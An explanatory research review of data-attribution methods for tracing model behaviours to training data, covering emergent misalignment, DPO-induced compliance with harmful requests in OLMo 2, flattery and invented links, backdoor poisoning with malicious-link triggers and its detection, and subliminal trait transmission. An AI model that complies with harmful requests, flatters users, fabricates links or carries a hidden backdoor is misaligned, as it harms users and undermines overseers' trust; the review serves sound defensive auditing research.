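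Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the rating, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating of about 1, while training on the selected examples gave a rating roughly ten times as high. So a dataset that seems nearly harmless as a whole may contain a small subset with a much stronger effect.

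The researchers also tried a shortcut that skips gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. This worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, whose text has no obvious connection with malice. Gradients seem most useful in cases like this, where reading the data would not reveal the problem.

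The shortcut did better on a more realistic dataset. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an "evil" rating of 0.8. Harmful examples in ordinary data may be obvious enough that gradients add little to finding them.

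### Equally bad examples with unequal effects

The results from the four mixed datasets don't show whether attribution can do more than separate good examples from bad ones. In an EleutherAI study, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used only bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and did the same with advice about cars and education. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

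Their query also went beyond a single answer. For each question, they contrasted the gradients of the model's better and worse answers, so that features common to all the answers, such as being in English, would cancel out. They then removed a fifth of the training data in different ways and trained again, using 12 random seeds each time. These are the results for career advice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
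|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The examples were all bad advice, but they did not all have the same effect. WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful text is, was much less useful here. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

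The contrast was larger when the researchers trained on small selections. Training on one 5% selection of the data led to 60% misaligned answers, and training on another led to 20%. When they split the data into ten equal groups by influence, training on groups with higher scores generally produced more misalignment, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends.

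But the scores did not identify a few documents that caused the whole problem. After Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of the examples, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A model trained only on the least influential examples also became misaligned, although it learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice on the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The scores may therefore partly measure how well an example teaches the model to give bad advice at all, rather than how much it encourages the model to do so on other subjects.

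Different models also responded to different examples. For two of the three subjects, two models' rankings of the examples were sometimes negatively correlated, while two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples according to another model's scores usually worked less well than using the model's own. As with the maps of OLMo's data, the source of a behaviour depends on the model as well as the text.

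Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. An inventory entry could therefore list the documents behind a behaviour without making clear what the model learned from them. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in small models, where influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

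Fine-tuning may also build on something the model learned much earlier. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identifies autoencoder features that control the misbehaviour in four open models, and traces them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The web documents may have helped create the features, but their topic alone was not enough to activate the features across the model's behaviour. The form of the text, or some trace of its having been written by a model, seems to matter too.

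### The behaviour has to be named first

Influence functions can improve an existing inventory entry. They can suggest whether a skill relies on stored answers or general procedures, and show which training data to examine. They can also lead a reader to documents that reveal a bad label, such as Rosser's "systematic refusal".

Influence functions require a query gradient, so researchers must first choose what to look for. Ruis and colleagues chose problems about slopes and equations, and Matlin and colleagues chose four benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues describe their method as a tool for "capability discovery", but it finds the data behind a capability that a benchmark already measures. A concept is a broader query than a single answer, but someone still has to decide to look for malice, for example, and find a direction that represents it. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by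 asking fine-tuned models questions unrelated to code.

Researchers can measure influence without specifying a behaviour, but they then lose information about what the data taught. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each example by how far it moves the model towards its final parameters. A document about enzymes and one about chess could get the same score even though they taught different skills.

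## Can these methods surface behaviours that nobody asked about?

Several studies have searched for behaviours without specifying them in advance, and a few have found some that no test would plausibly have covered. But the most surprising discoveries in language models came from examining the models' internal activity, not their gradients. Most of these discoveries also concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

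### Mistakes with the same cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method, InfEmbed, in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*. It looks for groups of test examples that a classifier gets wrong for the same reason, which they took to mean that the same training examples influenced the model's answers.

Comparing test examples by their influence scores for every training example would be slow, so InfEmbed represents each test example with 100 numbers. It takes the gradient of the loss on the example, keeps its components along 100 directions, and divides each component by the square root of the curvature in that direction. Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures of 4 and 1. A training gradient of (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and a test gradient of (4, −1) becomes (2, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the result of dividing by the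 full curvature, as an influence function does: 2 × 4 / 4 + 1 × (−1) / 1 = 1. Test examples with similar numbers therefore have similar influence scores, and k-means sorts them into groups.

Some of the groups were surprising. For example, in an image classifier with 1,000 categories, one group contained misclassified images of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

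Other groups were more predictable. If the method uses only the network's last layer, the similarity between two examples is

(error on example 1 · error on example 2) × (activity on example 1 · activity on example 2)

where the error is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. Examples with the same correct label and the same wrong prediction therefore tend to end up together. One group from a news dataset consisted of 45 business articles that the model had classified as world news. A simple table of correct and predicted labels would have revealed the same confusion.

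On a benchmark with planted errors, InfEmbed beat the previous best method in eight of nine comparisons. On another benchmark, it found 91% of the planted blind spots, compared with 85% for the next best method, but its false discovery rate was about twice as high (0.15 against 0.07). The user doesn't have to name the kind of error they hope to find, but the test data must include examples of it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

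### Gradient Atoms, step by step

Gradient Atoms applies a similar correction to training documents, so nobody has to collect mistakes first. Rosser's 5,000 documents were instruction-response pairs for fine-tuning Gemma-3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changed only a small add-on, so each document's gradient covers just the add-on's 2.2 million parameters.

The next step corrects for curvature, because the most sharply curved directions would otherwise dominate the results. Rosser uses EK-FAC, described in the previous section, to choose 50 directions in each of the add-on's 136 parts, which reduces each document from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. As in InfEmbed, Rosser divides each component by the square root of its curvature, so with curvatures of 100 and 1, a gradient of (10, 1) becomes (1, 1).

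Sparse dictionary learning then scales each list to a length of 1 and looks for 500 atoms that can rebuild the lists:

rescaled gradient of a document ≈ Σ (weight of the atom in the document) × (atom)

A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero, so a document that asks for corrections to a bulleted list might be 0.8 times a grammar atom plus 0.6 times a list atom. At Rosser's chosen penalty strength, a typical atom appeared in about 100 documents. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, it appeared in about 2,500, or half the dataset. With a penalty ten times as strong, every weight was zero.

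Each atom then gets a coherence score, which is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Rosser computes the score from the original gradients because a pattern that exists only in the compressed ones could be an artefact of the compression.

The last step reverses the compression, turning the atom into 2.2 million parameter changes. Researchers add or subtract these changes, a method called steering, to test whether the atom controls the behaviour that its documents share.

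### What the atoms contained

Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and only five were above 0.5. Those five covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic, and sorting items into categories. Rosser regards most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The clearer atoms captured types of task and formats, not subjects. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms, for example. Rosser steered the model with five atoms, using 100 questions for each and trying five strengths in both directions. A text search counted how often the behaviour appeared. These are the highest and lowest rates for each atom:

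| Atom | Coherence | Before steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is good evidence that this atom affects the behaviour. The reductions are less convincing because a damaged model may also stop writing lists or answering yes or no, and the model did stop making sense at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. Rosser points out that the text search measures surface formatting, not deeper changes in behaviour.

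Coherence was a poor guide to an atom's effect. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five but by far the largest increase. Some of the 457 atoms with coherence below 0.1 may therefore be useful too, but nobody knows which.

Although Rosser gave the method no labels, the atoms revealed little that was new. The best atoms were arithmetic, grammar correction and classification, all of which were in the training data, a general mixture that also included code. The least expected finding was the model's habit of asking for missing input. Rosser suggests that more natural data might produce different atoms.

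### How preference training teaches unintended lessons

Preference data has produced more surprises. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (rise in log-probability of the accepted answer − rise in log-probability of the rejected answer))

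Both rises are relative to the model before DPO, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Before training, both rises are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 0.1, if the accepted answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the loss drops to 0.47.

The formula reflects which answer won, but not why. If accepted answers tend to be longer, contain more links or comply with more harmful requests, the model may learn to do those things too. An auditor can look for such behaviours by comparing the accepted answers with the rejected ones.

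### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an unintended behaviour learned by OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which releases copies from before and after DPO along with the training data. Both copies refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier copy still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

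To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 that drew a harmful answer only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. For each one, they ran both copies' answers through the earlier copy and averaged its internal activations over each answer. They then subtracted the average for the earlier copy's answer from the average for the later copy's answer. They used the mean of the 150 difference vectors as a probe for the behaviour.

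They did the same for each training pair, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to the probe. Here is an invented example with three activations:

| Comparison | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Similarity to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: after DPO minus before | (4, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 4) | 1 |
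| Accepted answer complies, rejected one refuses | (5, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 3) | 0.96 |
| Accepted answer refuses, rejected one complies | (1, 1, 0) | (5, 1, 3) | (−4, 0, −3) | −0.96 |
| Accepted answer is longer | (2, 7, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 5, 0) | 0 |

In the real data, the highest-ranked pairs had harmful or explicit prompts, with an accepted answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. These pairs probably entered the data through automatic grading. Ai2 collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o score them against a rubric, and used the highest-scoring answer as the accepted one.

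Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated DPO:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four suspect models | 84% |

These results are good evidence that the probe found pairs that contribute to the behaviour. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the dataset, but if the 20 models supplied equal shares of the answers, dropping four of them would remove more than a third of the pairs. Swapping the labels slightly reduced the model's score in mathematics, and both removing pairs and swapping their labels made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

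This method uses activations rather than gradients. It was compared with LESS, a gradient-based method that ranked the training pairs using the same 150 prompts. The probe did better when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, and LESS did better when they removed the fewest. Once the probe was ready, using it cost about a tenth as much as LESS. The test covered only one behaviour and one gradient method, so it doesn't show that activations are always better. The two approaches are also related, since Kowal and colleagues showed that simple probes approximate their gradient-based method, Concept Influence.

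### Clustering prompts and training pairs together

The three reductions do not show that the method can discover behaviours. Xiao and Aranguri noticed this one in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, before they built the probe.

They also tried a search that needs no probe. They took random prompts from the same collection and computed a difference vector for each from the two copies' answers. They then compared these vectors with those of random training pairs and clustered both the prompts and the pairs by similarity.

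Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance for one cluster and refusal for the other, so in the second case the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs should have taught it. Other clusters reflected formatting changes and longer greetings.

So the search revealed that DPO was making the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though nobody had specified that behaviour. But the clusters mixed requests that had formatting instructions with requests that didn't, so Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have identified the specific behaviour they had noticed. A developer who saw the clusters would know that refusals had weakened, but might not realise that a word limit could trigger the change.

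Like InfEmbed, this search depends on its test prompts. If the random sample had contained no harmful requests, neither cluster would have appeared.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead extracts directions from a fine-tuned model's weights. In the samples checked of OLMo's training data, political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of examples, but none of the directions corresponded to it. Three directions concerned Midjourney, an image generator, although it appeared in only about 0.1% of examples. The researchers suggest that a subject's presence in the data may not be enough to change behaviour. Alternatively, the method may have missed what the model learned about politics.

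### What human raters reward

Researchers can search preference data before training a model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) subtracted the text embedding of one answer in each pair from that of the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, about four of them active for each pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that fitted other examples. They then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

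The researchers analysed seven datasets, including one from LMArena, a site where users vote for one of two models' answers. In that dataset, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found there. They read examples and found that voters often preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human preferences, complying with violent or illegal requests instead reduced the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who combine the two datasets may therefore be training a model on contradictory preferences.

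To test the finding, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena data. It chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, it chose the safe answer 46.2% of the time, with no clear loss elsewhere. Earlier research had already found that training on LMArena votes made models less safe, but this method identified the pairs responsible without being set up to look for refusals.

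The descriptions need careful reading. In another dataset, emphasising sustainability reduced an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, and the examples showed that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Opposition to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

The researchers also compared the features with explanations written by some raters. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one active feature, while 33.3% matched randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture real reasons, but a third of the explanations would match by chance.

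The embeddings in this study came from a separate model, so the results describe what a model could learn from the data, not what any particular model would learn. Features of single pairs can also miss contradictions between pairs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF by comparing similar records and found some whose labels conflicted with those of their neighbours. Filters that scored each record separately missed over 99% of these.

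### Predicting what preference training will change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Loeffler, Bergen and colleagues (2026) examined the preference data using the model they were about to train. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its OLMo 3 models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and grouped features that tended to be active together. They also grouped the preference pairs by the features present in either answer.

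For each group of pairs and each group of features, they then calculated

predicted shift = average (presence in accepted answer − presence in rejected answer) inside the group − the same average outside it

Suppose that, in a group of 100 pairs, a refusal feature appears only in the accepted answer 10 times and only in the rejected answer 40 times. The average is (10 − 40)/100 = −0.3. If the average outside the group is 0.05, the predicted shift is −0.3 − 0.05 = −0.35, so DPO should make refusals less common on this kind of prompt. Subtracting the outside average helps correct for general differences between accepted and rejected answers. For example, accepted answers are often longer, which makes many features more likely to appear in them.

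These predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how the model's features changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). Another version of the method, which starts from groups of similar prompts, had an R² of 0.58. Prediction is harder for this version because a group may contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Both versions measure predictions and outcomes with the same autoencoder, so failing to predict a behaviour that its features don't capture would not lower the R².

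*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, supports the idea that such predictions are possible. They used activations to predict how DPO would change the values a model expresses, with a rank correlation of 0.741. But they chose the values in advance, whereas Loeffler and colleagues searched for unexpected changes.

### Fan fiction, flattery and invented links

Loeffler and colleagues found that many pairs in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. They confirmed with standard safety tests that DPO made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Ai2 (2026) points out in an article about the work that those tests would have revealed this change anyway.

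The search by prompt found stranger behaviours. After DPO, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which describes the same research, reports that the team had expected flattery to increase overall, but their tests showed almost no change. The search therefore found a behaviour that broad tests had missed.

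Another group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the nearby fish. The accepted answers described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model responded enthusiastically to such requests. It gave more links when users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, and almost all the links the researchers inspected were invented. It also became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from.

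That last result is the closest any of these studies came to discovering a capability. The other results are tendencies. For example, the model that wrote about the pond could already write comic stories, so it needed no new skill and only had to stop refusing.

Goodfire also describes a test with planted data. The researchers altered 5% of the training prompts so that the accepted answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers. Goodfire says the method identified and removed the problem. But the researchers removed it using examples they had written to show the behaviour, so this is a better test of correcting a known problem than of finding an unknown one. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so independent tests of discovery would be especially useful.

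### Finding the data may not explain the behaviour

Loeffler and colleagues tried several ways to stop the model from learning the four prompt-specific behaviours. The best method for each reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not fully prevent the fan-fiction behaviour. The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier training stage, so DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

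An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that for most of the behaviours it covers in an OLMo model, removing the training documents chosen by attribution methods worked no better than removing random ones. For example, removing 10% of the documents did not reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

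One reason may be that many different documents can teach the same general behaviour. Training on coding problems alone still produced a model that leaned liberal and tended to present both sides of an issue. A search can therefore correctly identify documents that display a behaviour even if removing them would not change the model's behaviour.

### What the searches found blind

The findings differ in how much the researchers knew beforehand:

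| Finding | What people already knew |
|---|---|
| Snakes and clocks misclassified for a shared reason | Nobody had suspected a connection |
| Task types and formats in Gradient Atoms | The main tasks in the dataset |
| OLMo 2 complies when a harmful request has a word limit | The researchers had noticed it in user prompts |
| LMArena voters punish refusals | Training on the votes made models less safe |
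| DPO on Dolci weakens refusals | Standard tests already covered it |
| Flattery about physics | The team expected more flattery, but not in this context |
| Fan fiction about dying fish | Nothing |

The physics and fan-fiction results show that query-free discovery can work on a real dataset. But both came from preference data, where every accepted answer has a rejected one to compare it with. Pretraining text, the source of most of a model's skills, has no such pairs.

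Someone also had to recognise that these clusters mattered. A story about dying fish is easy to notice, but a reader without the right expertise might not see why a cluster of ordinary-looking chemistry questions is important. None of the studies measured how many unknown behaviours its search had missed.

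## Would they find a rare, hidden or dangerous capability?

Gradient methods can find most or all of the poisoned examples that teach a model a backdoor. However, in the published tests, researchers poisoned at least 1% of the training data, and a model may need a dangerous skill for a much smaller share of its data. No published study has used these methods to find a real dangerous capability that the researchers did not already know about.

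Backdoors are still the best test available, because the experimenters know which examples teach the hidden behaviour and can count how many of them a method finds.

### Separating poisoned examples by their gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced GraCeFul in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. They poisoned a tenth of the examples in four question-answering datasets. Each poisoned example had a trigger in the prompt, such as a particular sentence, and ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. Llama-2-7B models trained on this data gave the planted response to 82% to 99% of prompts containing the trigger.

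GraCeFul relies on a difference in how models learn. A backdoor links many different prompts to one response, which is simpler than learning to answer questions, and earlier research found that models learn it faster. The method has four steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient in the model's last layer, which converts internal activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a large table of numbers.
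2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. It rewrites the table as a mixture of slow and fast variations. GraCeFul keeps the slowest eighth in each direction, or 1/64 of the numbers.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers.
4. Split the examples into two clusters and discard the smaller one, on the assumption that an attacker would poison only a minority of the data.

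GraCeFul found between 87% and 100% of the poisoned examples, depending on the dataset and trigger. Models trained on the remaining data never gave the planted response in the tests. These results depended heavily on which layer the gradients came from. When Wu and colleagues used the first attention layer instead, the backdoor still worked on 60% to 99% of triggered prompts.

Splitting the data in two is risky, because there will be a smaller cluster even if nothing is poisoned. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this by scoring each example separately. They break the gradient table into simple patterns using singular value decomposition, which also gives the strength of each pattern. They take the 16 strongest and divide each strength by the total, which gives shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆ that add up to 1. The score is

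spectral entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With three patterns (and log 3 in place of log 16), shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.58, while shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would score 0.99. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because each one teaches both a normal answer and a response to the trigger. If the scores form two peaks, GradSentry puts its threshold at the low point between them.

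Their tests compared the two methods:

| | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples found (10% of data poisoned) | 89–100% | 100% |
| Average F1 when over half the data is poisoned | 50% or less | 99% |
| Clean examples kept when nothing is poisoned | 79% | 97% |

GradSentry found all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%. But at rates of 5% or less its average F1 was 82%, so roughly three in ten of the examples it flagged were harmless.

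Both methods need the training data, so an evaluator who has only the finished model cannot use them.

### Working back from a bad answer

Representation gradient tracing starts with a bad answer that somebody has already seen. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes gradients with respect to the model's internal activity instead of its parameters. Such a gradient indicates how the activity must change to make the answer more likely.

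For the bad answer and each training example, the method joins the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response into one vector. It then ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to the bad answer. The table gives the share of top-ranked examples that were planted, for Llama-2-7B. One task involved a backdoor, and the other mixed harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data.

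| Method | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 | Harmful data, top 10 | Harmful data, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5% | 6% | 0.1% | 10% |
| LESS | 12% | 7% | 90% | 24% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

These results are excellent, and the method could be very useful after an incident, although someone who has seen the planted response has already discovered the behaviour. The task may also have been easy, because the test prompts contained the same trigger as the poisoned examples and led to the same response. A search for unusual wording that they shared might have done well too.

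### Why a backdoor is easier to find

Poisoned examples are unusually uniform. In a dataset of 5,000 examples, a poisoning rate of 1% means 50 examples that all teach the same response to the same kind of trigger. But a model might learn to find security flaws from manuals, forum posts and source code by thousands of authors, with no shared phrase or format. There is little reason to expect the gradients of such varied texts to form one tight group.

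The data the searchers examined also included every poisoned example, whereas a sample of pretraining data may contain no examples of a rare skill. The planted backdoors also changed what the model tended to say, and a model needs no new ability to add a link to an answer.

Even for backdoors, a clean result on one check is weak reassurance. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) measured the traces of ten kinds of image-classifier backdoor in the images, the model's internal activity and its parameters. No family of attacks left consistently small traces in all three places, which is encouraging for defenders who use several checks. But different measurements often disagreed, and the paper notes that no finite set of checks can cover every possible means of detection.

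### How rare is too rare?

Suppose that a dangerous skill is a single quantum a long way down the list. Under the frequency law for quanta, with the exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, the chance that a random token depends on the *k*th most common quantum is about

0.079 / *k*^1.083

where 0.079 is the constant that makes all the chances add up to 1. For the millionth quantum, *k*^1.083 is about 3.15 million, so the chance is about 1 in 40 million. The table shows what this means for samples of different sizes:

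| Tokens sampled | Expected examples of the skill | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (gradient clustering, 2023) | 0.00025 | 0.025% |
| 780,000 (the Pythia-14M inventory) | 0.02 | 2% |
| 40 million | 1 | 63% |
| 800 million | 20 | Almost 100% |

One example would not be enough to form a group, because the algorithm behind the Pythia-14M inventory rejected groups with fewer than 20 tokens. Finding 20 examples would take about 800 million tokens, 80,000 times as many as Michaud and colleagues clustered. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, only about the 30 most common quanta would be expected to appear at least 20 times.

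A skill this rare could still be well learned. In 10 trillion tokens of training text, the model would encounter it about 250,000 times.

The frequency law may not hold so far down the list, but any skill needed for only one token in 40 million is hard to find in a random sample either way.

False alarms make rare examples even harder to find. GradSentry wrongly flagged about 3% of examples in clean datasets. At that rate, if one example in a million were poisoned, a reviewer would have to check about 28,000 harmless examples for each poisoned one. At the 0.06% rate on its two best datasets, the reviewer would still have to check about 600.

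Sampling more heavily from subjects that seem risky, such as virology or computer security, could make a rare skill common enough to form a group. Someone would have to choose the subjects, so the search would no longer be entirely query-free. It would still be broader than a test, because nobody would have to guess which skill within the subject the model had learned.

### Dangerous capabilities built from harmless skills

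A larger sample would not help if no single skill is dangerous. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology with possible harmful uses from the text they used to train language models. The models knew much less about the subject, but they answered questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

An accurate inventory of such a model would list reading comprehension but not the missing biology. The model could help with the subject once it had a search tool, but a reader of the inventory might conclude that it couldn't. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model.

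Checking combinations of skills quickly becomes impractical. A list of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most combinations are surely harmless or meaningless, but the list alone does not show which skills the model can combine.

### Traits that the data does not show

Reading the documents in a group does not reveal what they teach if they contain no visible sign of it, as in subliminal learning.

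*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and others told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to choose cats. Gradient clustering might well put these lists in one group, but a reader would label the group "number sequences".

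Attribution can sometimes find the training examples responsible for a hidden trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient-based methods on three models, with three animal preferences for each. EK-FAC, an influence-function approximation, was the most consistent at the level of single tokens. In one model, training on only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on all of them.

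Ranking whole examples was much less reliable. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the effects of EK-FAC's highest- and lowest-ranked examples did not differ statistically significantly. The signal may depend on a few tokens scattered across many examples, so averaging over each example would hide it. The researchers also had to name the animal first, which someone looking for an unknown trait could not do.

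Subliminal learning may be uncommon in practice. Nief and colleagues found that in open models it depended on fine-tuning a small add-on of the right size, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly faded when they changed the instruction at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instruction used in training, but in only 13% with no instruction. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

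In these studies, the student picks up a preference or another tendency, such as misalignment, from the teacher. The studies do not show that a model can learn how to carry out a cyberattack from lists of numbers, so for now subliminal learning is a more serious problem for an inventory of tendencies than for one of capabilities.

### Recovering a trait without naming it

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to finding a hidden trait without knowing what to look for. Their method, STIFLE, relies on one teacher being able to produce data for many different tasks. If every dataset transmits the trait about equally, but the student learns different abilities from each task, the trait should be the most consistent part of the changes to the student's parameters.

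Suppose that four copies of a student each train on a different task, and that their parameters can move in only two directions:

| | Trait direction | Ability direction |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Task 3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Task 4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 4 |
| **Variance** | 0.01 | 4 |
| **Mean ÷ variance** | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mainly towards the ability. Dividing it by the variance makes it point almost entirely towards the trait. STIFLE does the same calculation with real parameter changes, and also accounts for directions that vary together.

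The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data for ten tasks, including writing code, continuing lists of names and summarising news. For each task they tested, they calculated the trait direction from the other nine. Removing this direction from the student's changes could eliminate the animal preference without harming the task. Moving the student a long way along the direction made it mention the animal even when asked about unrelated things, such as the capital of France. A researcher who did not know the trait could therefore look for strange remarks in the student's answers.

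This is an advance because the calculation uses no information about the trait. But the experimenters knew the animal and measured how often the answers mentioned it, which is easier than recognising an unknown trait in a lot of odd text. STIFLE also returns a direction even when no hidden trait exists. It needs several datasets from the same teacher and a trait that appears consistently across them. Egan and colleagues leave behaviours that need a trigger, such as backdoors, to future work.

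STIFLE also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait, which could easily be false for a dangerous capability. If a model learns to find security flaws by learning to write better code, the two skills will vary together, and STIFLE will not separate them.

### Capabilities learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

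(score − average score) × gradient of the attempt's log-probability

Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.01, so the success gets a weight of 0.99 and each failure gets −0.01. The most important training text for this skill is therefore one the model wrote itself, perhaps by luck. No document in the original training data describes the successful method, so a search of that data can at best find the skills that made the first success possible.

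Researchers could still compute gradients for these attempts and use them to cluster the attempts or estimate their influence, but only if the developer had saved the attempts and the copies of the model that produced them. The usual influence formula fits poorly here because it assumes a fixed dataset, and without one early success the model would have made different attempts afterwards. The attribution studies in the previous two sections all used fixed collections of text.

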